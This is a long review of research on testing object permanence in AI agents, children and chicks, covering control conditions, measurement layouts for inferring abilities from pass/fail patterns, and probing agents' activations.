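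In the cup task, food drops into one of three walled enclosures. The agent climbs a ramp and drops into the enclosure it has chosen. It cannot get out again, so it has only one choice. In the control version, the walls are transparent or absent, so the food stays in view.

In the grid task, the agent stands on a large ramp and watches food fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. It then has to go down and drop into the same hole. In the control version, the holes are shallow, so the food stays visible.

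The chick task follows Chiandetti and Vallortigara. Food rolls from the centre of the arena to one side while the agent is frozen in place. In the test the food ends up behind a wall, and in the control it stays in view. Some versions add a blackout that starts while the food is still equally far from both sides. When the lights come back on, the agent has to infer where the food went from the way it was rolling, or by elimination if there is only one wall or one of the two walls is too low to hide the food.

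An agent could pass the cup and grid tasks without treating the food as still existing, by going to where it last saw the food and searching from there. This shortcut fails in a chick task with a blackout, because the agent last saw the food near the centre. Another shortcut is to go behind the largest wall, as the wall-searching agent in the invented example does. That works in many chick tasks but not in the cup task, where the three walls are equally wide, or in the grid task, which has no walls.

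Neither shortcut alone would therefore be enough for an agent to do well on all three families. The agent could still combine them, by going to where it last saw the food if it watched the food vanish and behind the largest wall if it did not. An agent that practised all three families might well learn this combination, though few designers would expect training to produce it by accident.

### Thirty children, ten trained agents and a searcher without memory

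Voudouris, Liu and colleagues tested the agents on 4,202 tasks. Of these, 1,830 were hidden-object tests, about 240 were basic tasks, such as rolling up a ramp or going round a wall to reach food, and the rest were controls.

The researchers trained five PPO agents and five Dreamer-v3 agents. All ten trained on all the basic tasks. One agent of each kind trained only on these, for two million steps. The others also trained on some or all of the controls, and two of each kind also practised 300 of the hidden-object tests. The longest curriculum ran for ten million steps.

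Voudouris, Liu and colleagues used two kinds of untrained agent as baselines. Five types of random agent, which either wandered or repeated randomly chosen actions, set the chance level. The other kind was a rule-following agent that approached food when it saw any, moved away from red zones and went round walls. It had no memory, so it kept no record of food that had gone out of sight. The researchers decided that an agent would have to beat both kinds to give robust evidence of object permanence.

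The 30 children were 4 to 7 years old, and half were 5. They came to a laboratory in Cambridge and used a small controller to help "Farmer John" collect apples. They began with a tutorial of 11 basic and control tasks, which they could repeat, and then played 38 hidden-object tests, with breaks for stickers. Three did not finish.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each player passed. In the last three columns, the first figure is for the control version and the second for the hidden-object test.

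| Player | Training | Basic | Cup | Grid | Chick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | – | 98.6 | 47.2 / 60.8 | 70.8 / 69.2 | 70.8 / 68.2 |
| Memoryless agent | none | 98.5 | 41.8 / 11.5 | 58.0 / 3.9 | 68.4 / 48.6 |
| Random agents | none | 34.4 | 12.5 / 6.7 | 8.7 / 3.3 | 7.2 / 3.1 |
| Dreamer 1 | basic | 80.5 | 4.2 / 2.1 | 44.2 / 3.7 | 12.9 / 6.7 |
| Dreamer 2 | basic, 300 controls | 9.4 | 3.2 / 0 | 42.9 / 3.1 | 20.2 / 4.8 |
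| Dreamer 3 | basic, all controls | 18.3 | 1.2 / 0 | 70.4 / 5.7 | 40.6 / 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | basic, 300 controls, 300 tests | 11.0 | 6.5 / 7.0 | 20.8 / 5.7 | 26.6 / 25.4 |
| Dreamer 5 | basic, all controls, 300 tests | 9.8 | 0 / 0 | 9.6 / 1.0 | 0 / 0 |
| PPO 1 | basic | 75.2 | 5.4 / 0 | 28.3 / 0 | 11.6 / 0 |
| PPO 2 | basic, 300 controls | 34.6 | 3.5 / 3.7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| PPO 3 | basic, all controls | 37.4 | 6.5 / 0.3 | 36.7 / 0 | 12.5 / 1.6 |
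| PPO 4 | basic, 300 controls, 300 tests | 10.6 | 0 / 0.1 | 3.8 / 4.7 | 0.2 / 0 |
| PPO 5 | basic, all controls, 300 tests | 5.3 | 0 / 0 | 4.6 / 3.1 | 0.6 / 0 |

The children did far better on the hidden-object tests than any other group tested, and hiding the food made no significant difference to their scores. The trained agents did badly on all three families of tests. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues conclude that only the children showed evidence of robust object permanence, and they say their conclusion about the agents applies only to the settings and curricula they used.

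### When a failed control makes a failed test uninformative

For most of the tests, the data cannot support the claim that the ten agents lack object permanence.

To pass the cup test, an agent has to recognise food, climb a ramp, drop in on the far side and remember which enclosure to choose. The control removes only the need to remember, so an agent with a perfect memory should pass both about equally often. Dreamer 1 passed 2.1% of the tests and 4.2% of the controls. Even with a perfect memory, it would have failed about 96% of the tests. We would expect the same failures from an agent that can't manage the ramps, regardless of what it remembers.

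None of the ten trained agents passed more than 6.5% of the cup controls, while the random agents passed 12.5%. So the cup test cannot show whether any of them kept track of the food. This matters for the overall scores because 1,512 of the 1,830 hidden-object tests were cup tests.

Some of the agents could not do the basic tasks. PPO 1 and Dreamer 1 each passed at least three-quarters of them, but the eight agents with longer training did much worse, and six of them fell well below the random agents. PPO 5, the PPO agent with the most training, passed only 5.3%. The most likely cause is that learning new tasks overwrote what the networks had learned earlier. The training totals fit a schedule of two million steps for the basic tasks and two million more for each new batch. If training dropped the earlier tasks when it added a new batch, the agents then went millions of steps without practicing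 them. The damage was uneven, since Dreamer 3 passed 70.4% of the grid controls but only 18.3% of the basic tasks.

The grid task is much more informative, because several agents could do the control. Dreamer 3's score fell from 70.4% to 5.7% when the holes were deep enough to hide the food. But Dreamer 3 had practised all the grid controls and none of the hidden-object tests, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the fall. Dreamer 1's results are easier to interpret, because it had trained only on basic tasks and both versions of the grid were new to it. It passed 44.2% of the controls and 3.7% of the tests. Dreamer 1 could evidently reach a hole when it could see the food inside, but when the food was hidden it did only about as well as the random agents, which passed 3.3% of the tests.

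This is good evidence that Dreamer 1 did not search for hidden food in the right place, but weaker evidence about what the agent retained. Its activations might have encoded the food's position even though its policy, trained mostly on visible food, did not use that information.

### A passing score without any memory

The memoryless agent passed 48.6% of the chick-style tests, although it could not remember where the food went. This is probably because its rules take it round walls that are in its way, and these arenas have at most two sides to look on, so it often comes across the food. Unlike the cup task, the chick task does not commit the agent to its first choice.

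Dreamer 4's score on the chick tests can be explained without object permanence, because an agent with no memory did nearly twice as well. Dreamer 4 passed 25.4% of the tests, about eight times the random agents' rate, and scored 26.6% on the controls. The small drop when the food was hidden is therefore not good evidence that it kept track of the food. Dreamer 4 had also practised some of these tests.

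The memoryless agent's results on the other two families help to show that the tests work. Its score fell from 58.0% on the controls to 3.9% on the hidden versions for the grid, and from 41.8% to 11.5% for the cups, as expected if only the hidden versions require memory. Other researchers have extended this check by trying the battery on synthetic agents that imitate object permanence.

The children passed only 47.2% of the cup controls, compared with 60.8% of the tests with the food hidden, but the difference was not statistically significant. They played just one cup control, during the tutorial, while they were still learning the game. The 47.2% fits 17 passes in 36 attempts (some children repeated the tutorial), which is too few to measure much.

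A poor control score also matters less when a player passes the test, because it leaves a failure unexplained but doesn't offer another explanation for a success. Children choosing at random would be right at most a third of the time with the cups and a quarter of the time on the grid, if their first choice of hole was final. The children did far better on both, though they may have simply returned to where they last saw the food, which works in both tasks. The chick tests were meant to exclude this shortcut, but the children's score of 68.2% there should be compared with the memoryless agent's 48.6%, and the children played only 18 of the 126 tests. Even so, few people would doubt that 5-year-olds have object permanence.

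### Did the PPO agents have a memory?

PPO can train networks with or without a recurrent memory. Trrrrr had one. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues do not report whether their PPO agents did, and many ready-made versions of PPO don't include one by default.

How to interpret the PPO scores depends on whether the agents had memory. Once the food has dropped into one of twelve deep holes, the view is the same whichever hole it fell into, so a network without memory must respond the same way in all twelve cases, however much it is trained. If the PPO agents had no memory, then many of their failures on the hidden-object tests were due to the designers' choice of network, not to what the agents learned in training.

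An agent can get around the test by storing information in its own position, for example by turning to face the food as it falls and then rolling straight ahead. The chick task prevents this by freezing the agent while the food rolls.

Dreamer-v3's learned simulator carries a summary of past observations forward from step to step, and the policy acts on that summary. The five Dreamer agents therefore had a way to remember where the food went, so where the controls make their failures interpretable, those failures reflect what the agents learned.

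### Measuring surprise instead of search

Bad steering would not matter if an agent, like a young infant, only had to watch. Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind built a watching test for a model called PLATO, which is not a reinforcement-learning agent. PLATO learned from videos of simulated objects rolling, falling and colliding, and its only task was to predict the next frame.

PLATO first turns each object in a frame into a short list of numbers. A second network uses these lists and those from earlier frames to predict the lists for the next frame. To measure the model's "surprise", the researchers square the difference between the predicted and real images at each pixel and add up the results over the whole video.

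The test videos come in sets of four. In one possible video, a ball rolls behind two pillars and appears in the gap between them. In the other, there is no ball. The researchers cut the two videos at a frame that looks the same in both and swap the endings. In one of the resulting impossible videos, the ball goes behind the first pillar and comes out from behind the second without crossing the gap.

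This method of cutting serves as a control because the impossible videos contain exactly the same frames, and the same pairs of neighbouring frames, as the possible ones. A model that detects only odd-looking images or sudden jumps would show equal surprise at both. To tell them apart, a model has to retain information while the ball is hidden.

The model gets a set right when its total surprise is larger for the two impossible videos than for the two possible ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across 5,000 sets for each physical concept, PLATO reached 89.1% on continuity, the rule violated by the ball with the two pillars, and 67.8% on object persistence. A comparison model that compressed the whole scene into one list of numbers, without separating the objects, got 71% on continuity and 51% on persistence.

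The researchers also calculated the relative surprise, (S₁ − S₀)/(S₁ + S₀). For object persistence, PLATO averaged 0.034, which means the impossible videos produced only about 7% more surprise than the possible ones. The effect was small but reliable across five training runs. PLATO did better on a separate set of videos modelled on a classic infant experiment, in which a plank swings up like a drawbridge and hides an object. Without further training, its accuracy was 97% on one version and 79% on another.

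PLATO's dataset supplied a mask for every frame, marking which pixels belonged to which object, and matched the objects across frames. PLATO therefore never had to discover that the ball coming out from behind a pillar was the one that had gone in, which is arguably a large part of object permanence. The masks were not enough by themselves, since PLATO showed no effect before training, but the result concerns a model that was given a world already divided into lasting objects. Traub, Becker and colleagues, in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, present Loci-Looped, which learns to combine what it sees with what it imagines about each object to keep track of objects while they are hidden.

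Surprise scores also rest on an assumption, stated in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), that a model whose predictions capture real physics should be less surprised by possible videos than by impossible ones. But a model that shows this difference may not have captured real physics, because a shadow or texture elsewhere in the scene might have made the impossible video more surprising. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) objects that most tests add up surprise over large parts of the image or long stretches of time, which makes it hard to tell whether the violation caused it. Piloto and colleagues had partly dealt with this by plotting surprise frame by frame. It rose at about the moment when each video became impossible, but they did not plot where in the image it came from.

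Researchers could adapt a surprise test for Dreamer-v3 by comparing its learned simulator's predictions with what happens, but not for PPO, which makes no such predictions. Even for Dreamer-v3, a good result would show only that the simulator predicts that hidden food will reappear, and the policy might still not search for it. Similarly, where infants of a few months look suggests that they expect a hidden object to still exist, but they don't search for it.

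### Chicks in a world where objects jump

Reinforcement-learning agents can acquire object permanence only through training, but animals may not need to learn it. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) controlled everything that 16 chicks saw from hatching to test whether contrary experience could make them lose object permanence.

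The chicks hatched in darkness, and each lived in its own chamber with a screen at each end. For the first four days, eight of them saw a single red object moving around an otherwise empty virtual room, so nothing ever passed behind anything else. Their food was grain, because a heap of grain does not hold together like an object, and the troughs were transparent.

In each test trial, when a chick walked up to the object, two virtual screens rose from the floor and the object moved behind one of them, where it stayed for two minutes. A camera recorded which screen the chick stood near. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent significantly more time near the correct screen. In a harder version, one of the screens slid to the centre, covered the object and carried it back to the side. Seven of the eight chicks also passed this version. The chicks could start a trial whenever they liked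 and averaged 1,351 trials each, so the results for individual birds are unusually reliable.

The second experiment used the other eight chicks. Four grew up in a natural world, in which the object went behind a screen and was still there when the screens came down. The other four grew up in an unnatural world, in which the object always turned up behind the opposite screen. Each chick saw thousands of these events, and both worlds were equally predictable. During testing, the screens stayed up. All eight chicks preferred the screen that the object had gone behind, and the two groups behaved almost identically. If the chicks in the unnatural world had learned its rule, they should have waited by the opposite screen.

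Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence. They suggest that waves of spontaneous activity, which move across the eye rather like objects, may train the chick's brain inside the egg. They do not rule out a role for experience. In earlier work, chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped along their paths did worse on tests of object permanence, so jumps seem to matter when the chick can see them.

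The blog post *Woods' new preprint on object permanence* accepts the data but proposes, as a hunch, a different mechanism. The chick's brainstem may keep a running map of places worth approaching and mark the spot where the object was last seen. This mechanism would have evolved for a world in which objects do not jump, and it would not learn from experience, so thousands of contrary examples would not change it.

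The shortcuts that O-PIAAGETS was designed to exclude are possible here too. A chick that waits where the object disappeared will choose the same screen in both worlds, whatever it expects to find there. The trials with the sliding screen count against this explanation, because the chick last saw the object in the centre. But only one screen moved in those trials, so a chick drawn to the screen that had moved would also have passed. Sliding the empty screen out and back too would help to show whether the chick expected the object behind the screen or was drawn to the movement. Wood and colleagues used the sliding screen only with chicks that had never seen anything hidden, so there is no such check on the chicks from the unnatural world.

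An agent trained by reinforcement in the unnatural world would presumably go to the opposite screen, because the reward would be there. Researchers have already raised agents in copies of the chicks' chambers, but to study how they recognise objects from new angles. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) gave agents the same visual experience as newborn chicks and only rewards they generated themselves. The agents developed a preference for the object they had grown up with, much like imprinting, but they were far worse than chicks at recognising it. They also varied much more than the chicks in what they learned.

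### More recent tests

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) sets object-permanence tasks for models that generate video. In some, objects pass behind a barrier, and the model must show them unchanged when they reappear. In others, an object goes into a container that then moves, so the model must keep updating the object's position from the container's, as the chicks had to with the sliding screen. For reinforcement-learning agents, *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) sorts memory tasks into categories from psychology, including object permanence, working memory and memory span.

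*EviCraft* (2026) measured how much Minecraft agents lose by not knowing about things out of sight. It tested them with and without facts about hidden parts of the world. The "Flash" models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs when given these facts, while the strongest agent without them did so in 72%, so having the facts helped more than using the strongest agent.

This comparison resembles a control condition in that it removes the need to find out what is hidden and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. It does not test object permanence itself, because an agent may never have seen the ore it needs and so could not remember where to dig. The weakest agent gained least from the extra information because it could not complete the chain of tools needed to use it.

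## How can abilities be inferred from a pattern of passes and failures?

Each control condition tests one explanation of a failure. When a test battery varies several things at once, such as how far away the food is and whether it is in view, researchers can estimate several abilities together from the agent's pattern of passes and failures.

### A hundred invented tasks

A hypothetical battery has 100 tasks in which an agent has to fetch food. The food is either visible or hidden and either near or far, with 25 tasks for each combination. One agent passes exactly the tasks with visible food, and another passes exactly the tasks with nearby food.

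| Tasks passed | Visible, near | Visible, far | Hidden, near | Hidden, far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-only agent | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Near-only agent | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

Both agents score 50%, but the visible-only agent seems unable to find hidden food, while the near-only agent seems unable to travel far. If a new task has hidden food nearby, we should expect the near-only agent to pass and the visible-only agent to fail, which we could not have predicted from their scores alone.

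The agents' results differ only in the two middle columns. If the battery had consisted of 50 tasks with visible food nearby and 50 with hidden food far away, both agents would have passed the same 50 tasks, and no analysis of the results could have told them apart.

In *Not a Number* (2022), Burnell, Burden and colleagues found that entrants in the 2019 Animal-AI competition with the same average score could have very different patterns of passes and failures. The paper shows these patterns as grids of an agent's success rate for each combination of two task features, such as the size of the food and its distance.

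Real results are messier than the invented table because distance varies by degree, one task may require five abilities, and agents sometimes pass by luck. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced measurement layouts, a statistical method for such data.

### From task features to a chance of passing

A measurement layout is a network of formulas that gives the probability that a particular agent will pass a particular task. The formulas, called linking functions, combine known features of the task with qualities of the agent that researchers have to estimate. These estimates make up the agent's cognitive profile, which contains ability levels, biases (such as a tendency to go right) and a noise level for results that the rest of the layout doesn't explain.

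Most of the formulas start from a margin, m, which is the agent's ability minus the task's demand. The logistic function turns the margin into a probability:

σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A margin of 0 gives a success rate of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. An ability is therefore measured in the same units as the demand. An agent with a navigation ability of 20 metres reaches food 20 metres away half the time. Under this formula, its success rate would drop from 95% at 17 metres to 5% at 23 metres, so the choice of units determines how sharply performance falls off.

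An ability level of this kind describes how an agent would perform across a range of conditions, including ones it has not faced. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities are dispositions and that common evaluation practice fails to measure them.

If a task needs two abilities and neither can make up for the other, the layout multiplies the two probabilities. An agent with a margin of 1 for navigation and 2 for eyesight has a 0.73 × 0.88 ≈ 0.64 chance of passing. If strength in one could make up for weakness in the other, we might average the margins instead, which gives σ(1.5), or about 0.82.

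The choice matters most when an agent's margins are far apart. With margins of −3 for navigation and 6 for eyesight, the average is still 1.5 and the prediction still 82%, but multiplying the two probabilities gives only 5%. The product makes more sense for fetching food, because an agent that sees the food perfectly still has to reach it.

A bias raises or lowers the margin. If an agent has a margin of 1 and a pull to the right of strength 1, its chance of passing is 88% when the food is on the right and 50% when it is on the left. Noise mixes in a constant that doesn't depend on the task's features. At a noise level of 0.2, the constant makes up 20% of the final probability.

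### Working backwards from the results

The formulas predict how an agent with a given ability profile will do on a new task. To infer the profile from the agent's passes and failures, researchers apply Bayes' rule to the same formulas. They start with little or no preference among ability levels, and after each result they give more weight to the profiles that made that result likely.

Suppose an agent fails to reach visible food at a distance of 3, and we want to compare a navigation ability of 1 with one of 5. The margins are −2 and 2, so the chance of failure is 88% at the lower ability and 12% at the higher one. The failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower ability by about seven.

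Now suppose the food was hidden, and other results suggest that the agent finds hidden food only 20% of the time even when it can travel well enough. The probability of failure is then 98% if its navigation ability is low and 82% if it is high, so a failure multiplies the odds of low ability by only 1.2. The failure is weak evidence about navigation because the agent's trouble with hidden food would also explain it.

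In practice, all the abilities are unknown at the start, and using tasks with different demands helps to estimate them together. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation. Calculating the abilities exactly is impractical, so they use a program to draw 2,000 plausible ability profiles for each agent, then take the average and spread of each ability across these profiles.

### Methods that need many subjects

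Psychologists have long inferred abilities from test results, but their standard methods compare many subjects. In factor analysis, researchers look for tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. If people who do well on one memory test also do well on others, a single factor may account for the pattern, and the researchers may call that factor memory.

In item response theory, researchers estimate a difficulty for every question and an ability for every person, often with the same logistic function. But they infer a question's difficulty from how many people in the sample get it wrong, whereas in a measurement layout the demand comes from the task itself, such as the distance to the food in metres.

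The results of factor analysis depend on which systems are sampled, which is awkward in AI because the systems keep changing. The ADeLe Team, a research group that includes several of the people behind measurement layouts, points out that factor analysis cannot reveal an ability that nearly every system in the sample has or lacks, because such an ability does not explain the differences between them. In the cup task, for example, all ten trained agents failed almost everything, so a factor analysis of their results could hardly have separated memory from the ability to climb ramps.

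The team also cites three analyses of language models that found three, two and one underlying abilities, respectively. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changing samples of models and narrow sets of tests. Item response theory has a related weakness, because adding new agents to the sample can change the estimates for the old ones, as Burden and colleagues note.

A measurement layout can be fitted to a single agent, but it needs many varied tasks to make up for having only one subject. Its designers also have to decide in advance which task features matter, which abilities those features require and how the abilities combine. The layout contains only the abilities they include, so it can't reveal an unexpected grouping, as factor analysis can.

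### Sixty-eight competition entrants

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI competition, using 69 of the simpler task configurations. Their layout included two abilities, navigation and eyesight, along with a left–right bias and noise. A task demanded more navigation ability when the food was farther away, and food behind the agent was treated as one and a half times as far away. It demanded better eyesight when the food was smaller.

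Two entrants, AirbrainNM and daydayup, passed 54% and 52% of the tasks, but their estimated abilities were quite different. AirbrainNM's estimated navigation ability was 1.50 and daydayup's was 3.48, on a scale that goes up to 5.3. AirbrainNM had the higher estimate for eyesight, 1.32 compared with 0.74, on a scale that goes up to 1.9. So AirbrainNM seems to have struggled more with distant food and daydayup with small food.

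The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The standard deviation of daydayup's navigation estimate was 1.26, and its noise level was 0.48, so the task features explained its results poorly. Sixty-nine passes and failures are also a small sample for estimating four quantities.

The biases are sometimes informative too. Eleven entrants that each passed 26% of the tasks had almost identical profiles, including a bias to the right, which suggests that they had submitted much the same agent. Trrrrr and ironbar each passed 99%, and their estimates were close to the top of both scales, so the tasks were too easy to show the limits of their abilities.

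To test whether the profiles could predict results on other tasks, the researchers then set aside a random 20% of the tasks, estimated each profile from the rest and predicted the results on the tasks set aside. They repeated this 15 times. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability of a pass and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), averaged over tasks. A lower score is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

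About half of the entrants passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks. For these entrants, the layout's predictions were more accurate than using the entrant's average pass rate as the prediction for every task. The layout did not have this advantage for the strongest and weakest entrants, partly because when an agent passes 99% of the tasks, predicting 99% for every task is hard to improve on.

The formula may also be a cause. As published, it gives an agent at the top of both scales at most an 87% chance of passing even the easiest task, because the largest possible margin for eyesight is 1.9.

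The average pass rate is an easy baseline to beat because it ignores everything about the task. Beating it shows that distance, size and position help to predict success, but not that "navigation" and "eyesight" are the right names for what differed between the agents.

### A blind test on thirty synthetic agents

Nobody knew the competition entrants' true abilities, so Burden and colleagues could not check the profiles directly. Instead, they made up 30 agents with known abilities. One group of the authors, Team A, wrote a rule for each agent that set its chance of passing each task in a selection from O-PIAAGETS, the object-permanence battery. Team A then generated passes and failures from these rules, without running the agents in an arena.

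Team B designed a layout and, without seeing the rules, tried to work out what each agent was like. Both teams knew the test battery and the general kinds of ability and bias involved, so Team B had a better idea of what to look for than an outsider. Its layout included seven abilities: object permanence, memory, eyesight, crossing flat ground, and coping with ramps, platforms and red zones.

Two of the agents closely resemble the invented example at the start of this section. Agent 2 passed each task with a probability of 50%. Agent 6 had object permanence and passed 95% of tasks without a red zone but only 10% of those with one. Their overall pass rates were 50% and 53%.

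Team B used the estimates to correctly describe Agent 2 as random and Agent 6 as having object permanence but being unable to handle red zones. On held-out tasks, the layout's Brier score for Agent 6 was 0.067, compared with 0.250 for a prediction based on the agent's average. Both methods scored 0.250 for Agent 2, because no method can predict random passes and failures.

Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly, by the researchers' own qualitative comparison. On held-out tasks, the layout predicted better than the average for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five.

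The researchers also compared the estimated abilities with the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. For object permanence, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose rules used only features that Team B had included in the layout. Leaving out a relevant feature therefore seems to have made the estimates much less accurate, though not for every ability. The error for eyesight was larger among those 13 agents (0.24) than across all 30 (0.16).

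Agent 23 shows that a good prediction can come with a wrong explanation. Team A had designed it to find hidden food in the cup task but not in the grid or chick tasks. Team B's layout had no feature for the type of task, and the cup tests were the only hidden-object tests without platforms, so Team B attributed the agent's results to trouble with platforms combined with weak object permanence.

Yet the layout predicted Agent 23's held-out results almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012. The held-out tasks could not expose the mistake because they had the same overlap between platforms and task type. A grid test without platforms would have exposed it.

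Some of the other errors depend on what one counts as object permanence. Agent 18 had object permanence by design but got confused when there were many possible hiding places, and Team B described it as having somewhat weak object permanence. In the layout, the demand on object permanence was the time the food spent out of sight multiplied by the number of hiding places. One could equally call that a demand on memory. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists usually discuss object permanence as either present or absent, so putting it on a scale was the designers' choice.

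### The agents that returned to the last-seen location

Agents 15 and 16 had no object permanence. They went to where they had last seen the food, a shortcut that fails only in chick tasks with a blackout. Agent 15 passed every task in which the shortcut works and failed all the others. Agent 16 was slightly less consistent.

Team B concluded that both agents had object permanence. The agents' pass rates were 99% and 94%, and the layout put their object permanence at the top of the scale.

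Burden and colleagues advise designers to suspect a missing ability or bias, or too few tasks, when the estimates are very uncertain. Here, the estimates for both agents had little uncertainty, and their noise levels were close to zero.

The battery contained the evidence needed to catch Agent 15, since all its failures were in chick tasks. But the layout described hidden-object tests by whether something blocked the view, how long the food was hidden and how many hiding places there were. It had no feature for whether the food had moved after the agent last saw it, so no combination of ability levels could represent an agent that passes when the food stays put and fails when it moves. Only 36 of the hidden-object tests were chick tests, compared with 359 cup tests and 191 grid tests, so a few unexplained failures there barely affected the estimates.

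Researchers can use a layout to compare only the explanations they include in it. If an agent returns to where it last saw the food and the layout omits that explanation, the calculation will attribute the agent's results to whichever listed ability fits best. More tasks of the same kind will reduce the estimate's uncertainty without correcting the mistake. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tests more weight when an agent does well on everything else. Adding a feature for unseen movement would be more direct. Either way, researchers have to think of the shortcut first, as they do when designing an ordinary control condition.

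The layout can still help them think of it. A researcher who listed the tasks that Agent 15 failed despite a confident prediction of success would have found only chick tasks, and might have asked what those tasks had in common.

### Teams of agents and language models

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied measurement layouts to the Melting Pot contest, in which groups of agents met unfamiliar partners in 51 held-out scenarios. Some entries had learned their policies and others followed hand-written rules. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative skills it required, such as reciprocity or following conventions.

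Higher-scoring entries did especially well when these demands were absent, and some lower-scoring entries were estimated to be better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winner used rules written specifically for the contest's environments. A high score in this contest, which was meant to measure cooperation, was therefore not good evidence of cooperative ability.

This study compared the layouts' predictions with those of ordinary machine-learning models that received the same labels, which is a harder standard than the average score. The layouts were competitive, but both approaches predicted poorly for several entries. Tešić and colleagues excluded from their analysis any entry that the layout could not predict well enough.

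They also kept only seven of the 16 demands, dropping duplicates and any demand that was not associated with lower scores. This is understandable, because a demand should make a task harder, but it means they used the contest results to help choose the abilities as well as to measure them.

For language models, the most prominent work of this kind is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Zhou and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. The demands of a written question can't be measured in physical units, as the distance to food can, so experts wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, including reasoning, attention and several fields of knowledge. A language model then used the guides to rate each question, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains.

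The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, reports results for 15 language models, none newer than early 2025. When a model got one question right and another wrong, on tasks left out of the fitting, the method gave the question it got right a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The team says the scales could be extended to embodied systems, but the published test did not include reinforcement-learning agents like those in the Animal-AI arena.

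Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, combined this kind of rating with measurement layouts to profile six language models on 19,535 questions. Object permanence had the lowest average estimate of the eight abilities. But the questions were mostly text, so the estimate is for reasoning about objects described in words. The researchers also had trouble separating object permanence from other abilities that the same questions required.

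They also checked their method on 20 synthetic agents and recovered the abilities well, but they generated the agents' answers with the same formulas they used in the analysis. Prunty and colleagues point out that such a test shows only that the calculation works when its assumptions are true. Burden and colleagues' test was more demanding because Team A was free to invent agents that Team B's formulas could not describe.

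## When does a probe show that an agent has and uses a piece of information?

A measurement layout can indicate that an agent has object permanence when the agent is only returning to where it last saw the food. Probes use the agent's activations as evidence instead of its test results.

### From recorded activations to a score

Suppose we want to know whether an agent's recurrent memory holds the position of food that has rolled behind one of two walls. We run the trained agent for 1,000 episodes and save its activations at every step. We label each step "left" or "right" using the food's true position, which the simulator records. We keep only the steps when the food is out of sight, then train a classifier to predict the label from the activations in 800 episodes and test it on the other 200. The agent's network stays fixed throughout.

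We split the data by episode because neighbouring steps have almost identical activations. Otherwise, a probe trained on steps 50 and 52 of an episode could get step 51 right by memorising that episode.

The usual choice is a linear classifier. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function:

P(left) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b).

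If there are more than two possible answers, the probe has a set of weights for each and picks the answer with the highest total. Researchers in computer vision and language processing began probing the intermediate layers of networks this way in 2016, as Hewitt and Liang recount in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019).

Plain accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If a property holds in 90% of states, a probe that always answers yes is 90% accurate, whatever the activations contain. Balanced accuracy averages the probe's accuracy on each kind of state. This probe is right on 100% of the states with the property and 0% of the rest, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

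Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studies an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent never visits most squares of the board, so the researchers used the macro F1 score, which also gives each possible answer equal weight. Always answering yes in the 90% example gets a macro F1 of about 0.47 out of 1.

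Saying that an agent knows where the food is could mean that the food's position can be decoded from the agent's activations, that training put this information there, or that the agent's behaviour depends on it. A probe score of 95% is direct evidence only of the first, and some of that accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned.

### How much did the probe learn by itself?

A large enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any labelling of the inputs, as long as the activations distinguish one input from another. Hewitt and Liang therefore also trained their probes on arbitrary control labels. They were studying ELMo, a language network, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so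 the probe has to memorise them word by word.

They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was barely better at the real task but far better at memorising arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe still got 71% of the arbitrary labels right, so using a linear probe does not rule out memorisation.

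Control labels for an agent should preserve any regularity that the probe might exploit, such as a link between the label and the time step. If food that rolls left tends to stay hidden longer, a probe could predict the direction fairly well by decoding how late in the episode it is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position in the text, so that the control probe can use only the position. In the arena, we could shuffle "left" and "right" among episodes at the same time step.

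Another control is to shuffle the labels of whole sequences before training the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for networks that track whether a count is odd or even. The control probes' accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while probes trained on the true labels reached at least 99.97%.

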